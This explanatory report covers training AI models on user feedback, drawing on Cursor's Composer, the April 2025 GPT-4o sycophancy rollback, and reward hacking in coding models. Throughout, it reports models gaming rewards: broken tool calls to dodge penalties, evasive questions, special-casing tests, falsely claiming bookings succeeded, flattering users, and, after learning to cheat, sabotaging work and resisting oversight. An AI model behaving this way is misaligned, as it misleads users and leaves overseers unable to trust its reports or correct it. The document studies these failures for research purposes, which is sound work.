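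The policy gradient makes such a mistake slow to correct. Suppose an early version of Tab made poor suggestions in a new programming language, and training taught it to stay silent there. The model has since improved, and users would now accept 60% of its suggestions. If it shows one with probability q, the average update to the log-odds of showing is

q(1 − q)(0.6 − 0.25).

This is 0.0875 at q = 0.5 but only about 0.0035 at q = 0.01, roughly 25 times smaller. At q = 0, learning in this situation stops.

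Because a code editor can see the programmer's next edit, engineers could partly solve this problem by comparing that edit with the suggestion Tab withheld. A match would show that the suggestion was right, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, since people also accept code they would not have written themselves.

The other remedy is exploration, which Tang and colleagues consider appropriate only where safety and ethics permit it. These concerns are much weaker here than for a hospital that withholds risk scores, because an unwanted line of code distracts a programmer only for a moment.

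### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a task, and Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands, often over many steps. Its main training takes place in simulated coding sessions, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as close copies of real ones. But a computer is easier to simulate than the person directing the work, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out. They therefore added training on real use, in a repeating cycle:

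1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, which yields billions of tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The training system turns these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The engineers run the new checkpoint through a set of tests. These include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
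5. If performance has not become significantly worse, they release the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of Composer in a day. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or close to it. Each update still needs a large batch of data because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

CursorBench is meant to resemble ordinary requests, which are brief but require a lot of work. The median task description is about 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. The benchmark can reveal a badly damaged checkpoint, but engineers could miss a small decline unless they run enough trials.

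In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Cursor didn't publish margins of error or say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count as kept. Users typically responded to an edit within an hour, so a five-hour cycle can capture code that someone quickly deletes, but not a bug that turns up a month later. Users may also keep code they haven't read.

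The company expects agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer. Each reaction would then be easier to interpret, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing structured requests called tool calls. Cursor at first dropped training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards.

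Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward, but the Tab reward can serve as an illustration. If Composer has a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, so Composer scores better with a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded and counted as 0. At a 40% chance of success, an honest attempt earns +0.15 on average, so a broken call gains nothing. Under this reward, a broken call scores better on every task with less than a 25% chance of success.

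Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but policy gradient training could produce them without any plan. When attempts at hard tasks fail, training makes valid tool calls less likely on those tasks. Other outputs must then become more likely, and these can include broken calls because training never penalised them.

The same filter would have made the results look better. Suppose Composer faces 60 easy tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. If it attempts them all, it completes 52 on average and the mean reward is 0.27. If it breaks its tool calls on every hard task, the filter leaves only the easy ones in the data. The mean reward then rises to 0.55, although Composer completes only 48 tasks on average.

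Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken tool calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call carried a penalty of 0.25, the same as a rejection in the Tab example, an honest attempt would be the better choice whenever it had any chance of success.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, because Cursor wants Composer to clarify ambiguous requests. But however many questions Composer asked, the reward never shifted back in favour of editing. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate. It has not published the new formula.

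In the Tab example, showing no suggestion also gets a reward of zero. That is reasonable because the programmer keeps typing, whereas a programmer who asked Composer for a change and got a question still doesn't have the change.

A fixed penalty for each question would be a crude fix, because it would discourage useful questions as much as evasive ones. With Tab's reward values, a penalty of 0.2 would lower the chance of success at which an edit becomes worthwhile from 25% to 5%.

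It would be better to credit a question for what happens next. If the user's answer raises the chance of success from 10% to 80%, the average value of the next attempt rises from −0.15 to 0.55. Tang and colleagues derive the general rule that a question has value as a source of information only if the answer could change what the assistant believes, is allowed to do or should do next.

### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

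Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step between the user and the reward can contain a fault. But they argue that the hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done, which in effect turns each hack into a bug report.

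This argument has some merit, because simulated coding tasks have no real users to object. A user who gets a third question instead of an edit may complain or switch to another model, and those reactions reach the company even if the reward doesn't include them.

But Cursor's examples give the claim little support. The company caught the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, and its account doesn't mention complaints. When a tool call was broken, the system discarded the whole example, so a user's annoyance could not have corrected the model through the reward.

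Developers can also catch hacks in simulations, without real users, by watching for behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks that monitoring tools exposed. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an outside library. While training Composer 2, Cursor also noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage both habits.

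The company's argument that a higher reward means a better model by definition also holds only if the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs where it doesn't. Users can object only to what they notice, so they may keep code with a hidden flaw as long as they keep good code. An unnoticed shortcut may do further harm, since some shortcuts change how a model behaves more generally.

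So the claim is plausible for hacks that quickly annoy people but weak for the rest. Live training also exposes users to a hack until somebody fixes it, while a hack found in simulation can be fixed before it reaches them. A fair test would put the same fault into a simulated reward and a live one, then compare how long it takes to find the fault in each.

### Turning a reply into a training signal

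Users either keep an edit or don't, but they often also write what was wrong with it. A single reward captures little of this detail, especially in long sessions. One bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so training can hardly discourage it.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with this by inserting a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint lowered the probability the model gave to the wrong tool. Cursor then trained the model, on that turn only, to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those with it.

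A user's next message can play the part of the hint. In the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, x is the conversation so far, y is the model's response and o is the user's next message. The researchers show the model both x and o and calculate how likely it would now be to produce each token of its original response. The training signal for token i is

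A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)],

where y_<i stands for the earlier tokens of the response. This signal takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient, so training makes a token less likely if A_i is negative and more likely if it is positive.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been YES or NO only. Suppose the model gives a comma after YES a 60% probability, but only 6% once it has seen the complaint. The comma's signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. If the complaint leaves the probability of YES unchanged, the signal for that token is zero. The update therefore discourages the extra words but not the YES. When the user's next message is about something else, the signals are close to zero for every token.

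*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates scoring a response from extracting advice on how to improve it. A judge model reads the reply to each of the agent's responses and scores the response +1, 0 or −1 by majority vote. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. For example, a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first produces both a score and a hint, while a thank-you produces only a score. With simulated users, the agent adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions.

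Users can also be wrong about a response. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) draws on conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant, and labels each reply by whether the user approved and whether that verdict was fair. If the assistant follows its instructions and the user rejects the result anyway, the verdict is negative but unfair. A system trained only on user approval could learn from such cases to ignore instructions.

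### How much follow-up messages help

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on real chatbot conversations. They used 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback, and for one model they repeated the training with 14,000 chosen at random. That model, Qwen3-8B, scored as follows:

| Test | Before training | Trained on selected conversations | Trained on random conversations |
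|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, and the maths and coding score fell on random conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 in general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points in maths and coding. Training it instead to imitate the chatbot's responses in the same conversations lowered its helpfulness score to 18.9, so the useful information was in the users' reactions. The data was off-policy because the responses came from older OpenAI models, and fresh conversations might give better results.

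Some of these tests use AI judges, which may overlook what feedback has fixed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a large and a small model revise responses that users had criticised. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the user's feedback and 70% without it. The small model fixed it in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision to the other only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

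This may partly explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi found that feedback from chatbot logs didn't help on complex questions. But the figures for real conversations are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem. The evidence is firmer for responses into which the researchers had inserted errors, where feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. Both experiments gave the models the feedback while they were revising, so neither measures how much they would retain after training.

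### When feedback should not become a general rule

If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction is right for that person, but a model that learned it as a general rule would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort criticisms from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to all users with the same request. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications.

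Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into its separate points and sort them by asking whether a response could fully satisfy the original request without the point:

- If it could not, the point is a "Fix", and the model learns it as default behaviour. Correcting a factual error is an example.
- If it could, but the point is a compatible refinement, it is a "Spec". A request for an analogy about kitchens belongs here, as would the vegan recipe.
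- If the point is ambiguous, contradicts the request or asks for something unrelated, it is "Null", and the model learns nothing positive from it.

The system trains one add-on to the model for the Fixes and another for the Specs. The second takes a new request and the first add-on's response, then determines whether a refinement is needed. This works best when the request contains a clue. A plain request for pasta doesn't show that the person is vegan, so the system would also need some memory of the user.

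Programming teams have local preferences too. A pattern that one company requires may be against the rules at another. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which could learn a team's habits without imposing them on everyone else.

A model can learn one user's preferences quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reactions of a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its responses to the original model's more than 85% of the time. In a separate run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour too. They warn that users could exploit this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish honest corrections from hostile ones. In a shared model, a persistent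 group of users could change the responses other people receive.

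## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user ratings and a more flattering chatbot

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 it added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Some users' ratings had helped shape a model shared by all of ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people each week.

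### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in the week of the rollback and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation for The New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), added details from current and former employees.

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update.
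- **Friday 25 April:** The update reached everyone, and complaints about flattery began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
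- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new system prompts. In the old one, OpenAI instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and in the new one, to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old wording had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The prompt could be changed quickly because this did not require changing the model's weights.

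The rollback only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the "too sycophant-y" ones. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Adding up the rewards

OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good responses, then applies reinforcement learning, as Cursor did. Several signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

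R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI has not published its formula, but it says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, along with fresher data, changes to memory and other changes. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company,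 that the training gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the existing rewards put a candid reply 1.0 points ahead of a flattering one, and three separate changes each favour flattery by 0.4. Suppose also that training maximises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βR) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes. With β = 5 and a starting model that gives either reply half the time, the results are:

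| Changes included | Candour's lead | Chance of a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

An engineer who tested each change alone would see candour win 95% of the time and might reasonably approve all three. Together the changes reverse that result, but removing any one of them would put candour back in front, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause.

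OpenAI tests changes separately and then tests the combined model, so the example explains how the flattery could arise but not why nobody stopped it.

### Why approval favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the chance that the starting model agrees. Under the ideal training rule above, that chance changes by

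p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βR) over agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never agrees, so a model that is sure of a fact should drift little.

The researchers then tested public reward models, which learn from people's choices between responses and then score new ones. For each question containing a user's mistake, they compared the scores of 64 agreeing replies with those of 64 corrections. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

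Thumbs ratings could be more biased towards agreement than the judgements of paid raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that share it. They did not test this.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's written principles discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

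The A/B test had a different weakness. It compared candidate versions on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if training had taught a model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would register as an improvement. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of the version OpenAI later released, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

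Some expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, testers warned OpenAI and it released the model because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

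It is less clear why the public objected to a model that A/B testers had liked. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which fits the idea that people enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition. The people who complained may also have differed from the average tester.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a release even if the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from new tests covering unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and conversations about mental health.

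### Simulated users with a weakness

Months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown a more serious version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the latest version and trained on those.

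In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for encouraging it. The model had already been through safety training and at first almost always behaved properly in these two settings, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

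The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these people while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when they weren't described as gullible, as long as some other cue distinguished them.

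Standard tests can easily miss such targeting. The 2% model scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the cues. Reading real conversations would work better. If the model misbehaved with the susceptible 2% of users and nobody else, a reviewer reading 100 random conversations would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one case, though it might look like an isolated mistake.

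The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

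These simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how often real ratings would have such effects. They do show that a small group of users can be enough to cause them, and that good average results would not rule them out.

### Does preference training create sycophancy?

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text, instruction tuning teaches it to imitate good responses, and preference training teaches it to favour better responses over worse ones. Many researchers have blamed the preference stage for sycophancy, but recent comparisons of open models found that it played a smaller and less consistent role.

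*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open model families after each training stage. The tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, sides with the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

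*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same model families. The team asked the models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then challenged their answers. The table compares both teams' results before and after preference training.

| What the test counts | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
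|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned under rebuttal (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreement with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Advice that protects the user's self-image (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers dropped after a challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12% → 32% | slight fall |

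Blank and colleagues traced much of the rise in sycophancy in OLMo 3 to the models that wrote its training examples. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote every preferred response and a very small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, but swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false claim. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so a developer could not have prevented the problem by looking for flattery in the data.

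Another reason for the conflicting results is that "sycophancy" covers different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families, measuring how strongly each favoured its own answer and how far a user's claim shifted that preference. If a model assigns the right answer four times the probability of a wrong one, a claim must raise the odds of the wrong answer over the right one more than fourfold to change the model's reply. Later training made models favour their own answers more strongly, so they switched less often even when a claim shifted the odds just as much.

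A claim placed before the question influenced all the base models, more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give in during a conversation came mostly from later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers. This tendency was present after instruction tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

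These results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from AI judges and from pairing stronger models with weaker ones, not from users rating their own conversations. The models are also small, and much of their instruction data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, as Yang and colleagues point out. But the results make it unlikely that dropping user ratings alone would remove sycophancy.

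### How more recent models score

Sycophancy remains common in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude models for personal guidance, and found it in 9% overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

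Sycophancy scores depend heavily on the test. Google's Gemini had earlier ranked as the most sycophantic model covered by the rebuttal test that Yang and colleagues used, but as the least sycophantic on their self-image test. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test that contained only wrong suggestions, so *SycoBench-600* (2026) also checks whether an assistant accepts correct ones. Its results for seven assistants varied widely, and an assistant's willingness to change its answers did not mean that it could tell good corrections from bad.

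### Using ratings without rewarding flattery

Ratings are useful because they cover far more situations than testers can think of, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' reactions also exposed the fault in the April update within two days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. But ratings can mislead, because people like agreement and can't penalise a failure they don't see, such as a booking that never happened.

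Both arguments are sound, so ratings should probably be used more to find problems than to reward the model. A person who investigates a cluster of bad ratings can check whether the answers were wrong or merely unwelcome. If the ratings go straight into the reward, the model learns to avoid both kinds of answer. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

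That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, and return visits are a poor substitute, since the April model did well on daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in an earlier study of 981 people, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding is a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of benefit.

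Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than it was in the starting model. If the flattering reply in the three-change example endorsed a false belief, the penalty would be 0.2 and would cut the chance of flattery from 73% to 50%, the starting model's rate. The method would not reduce flattery below that rate, which is a serious limit if most sycophancy comes from earlier stages, as Yang and colleagues found. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

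A company can use a sycophancy test to block a release without knowing what caused the sycophancy. Such a test would probably have caught the April update, which flattered people openly, but it could miss behaviour aimed at a few users. The company also has to accept the result when usage figures favour release. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. OpenAI then made it warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

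## Coding models rewarded for passing tests: how a learned shortcut spreads

Developers often train a coding model by running its programs against automatic tests and rewarding the model when they pass. Unlike the thumbs ratings that made GPT-4o more flattering, test results can't be improved by flattery, but a program can still pass its tests without doing its job. A model can learn to exploit gaps in its tests, much as Composer learned to exploit gaps in a reward based on users' reactions. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this habit sometimes changes how a model behaves on matters unrelated to code. The habit can also spread from one agent to another without retraining.

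### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests use three lists whose answers are 7, 12 and 40. Code that checks for those three lists and returns the stored answers will pass and earn the same reward as a correct solution, though it fails on every other list. Other shortcuts earn that reward by avoiding the tests, for example by ending the program with a success code before they run.

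How often models cheat is usually hard to measure, because anyone with a reliable measure of real success would have used it as the reward. *Countdown-Code* avoids this problem with a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical task or tamper with the program that tests it, and the researchers can check the mathematics separately. In ImpossibleBench, a collection of programming problems that several later studies use, one expected answer in each set of tests is wrong, so correct code always fails and a pass is strong evidence of cheating.

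How fast a model learns to cheat depends on how hard the honest route is. Suppose a cheat always passes, an honest attempt passes with probability p, and the model cheats on a share h of its attempts. In the simplest policy gradient, the average update to the log-odds of cheating is

h(1 − h)(1 − p).

When the model cheats on half its attempts, the update is 0.24 if honest attempts succeed 5% of the time and 0.025 if they succeed 90% of the time. The model therefore learns to cheat almost ten times as fast on the hard problems. As with the suggestions that Tab never showed, the model learns nothing from a cheat it never tries, so someone who wants to study a model that cheats may have to show it how to cheat.

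Heavy reinforcement learning seems to encourage cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models and reports that the one with heavy reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of cases and the one without in 0.6%. The quality of the grader also matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained with a grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The same model almost never did when trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader.

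### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The first clear sign that a narrow coding habit could have wider effects came from a different kind of training called fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

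As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or unethical answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. Some answers recommended crimes, and others said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. These models did not give harmful answers to other questions. The researchers concluded that the effect probably depends on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

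### What Anthropic found

In these experiments, the model imitated bad examples written for it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model changes in the same way when it learns to cheat through rewards. They used coding environments from Anthropic's training of its Claude models.

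Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover the shortcuts by itself, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). Anthropic's researchers therefore taught the model about them beforehand, in one of two ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, describe both in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one, the model trained on invented documents that described the shortcuts, much as it might have read about them on the internet. In the other, the instructions for each task described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing tests that the shortcuts could defeat.

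Anthropic reported that the documents alone did not make the model misaligned. But after the model learned to cheat, it did worse on all the evaluations of unrelated behaviour. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, sabotaged work and became less cooperative with human oversight, though none of this had earned a reward in the coding tasks.

Three remedies helped. The most direct was to prevent the cheating. Another was safety training based on human preferences, which worked better when it covered more varied situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that when this training used chat-like requests, it removed the misbehaviour from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% remained in some evaluations where the model worked as an agent.

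The remaining remedy is to leave the loopholes open and tell the model during training that using them is acceptable. When Anthropic tried this, the model still cheated, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The permission had to be present while the model produced its answers. When the researchers instead added it to finished transcripts and trained the model to imitate them, the misalignment remained, especially in agentic work.

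Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so developers still have to close loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a small model to compare inoculation with two ways of penalising the cheats a monitor detects. With the best methods, the model performed about as well as one trained in an environment without the loophole.

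### Why a permission might change so much

The leading explanation is that training reinforces a general character in the model. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including dishonest ones. Rewarding it for cheating makes it more likely to imitate the dishonest ones, who also behave badly in other ways.

A made-up calculation illustrates the explanation. Suppose the model behaves like one of two characters, an honest one that cheats on 1% of tasks and a rogue that cheats on 50%. The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of the honest one. If training treats every rewarded cheat as evidence about which character is acting, each cheat multiplies the rogue's odds by 50. The rogue's probability rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one cheat and 71% after two. But if the instructions permit cheating, the honest character might also cheat on 50% of tasks. Cheating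 is then no evidence of dishonesty, so the odds don't change.

This calculation fits several findings, although training does not literally perform it. It explains why training on insecure code was harmless when users had asked for such code. It also implies that instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly should protect better, because they bring the honest character's rate closer to the rogue's. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that pattern and suggests using it to choose instructions before an expensive training run.

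Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, in this case about 2.1 million. Then they looked for patterns that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They named the most important one the "toxic persona", because in ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the pattern directly.

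In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a developer could teach the permission in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when another speaker argued against it. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

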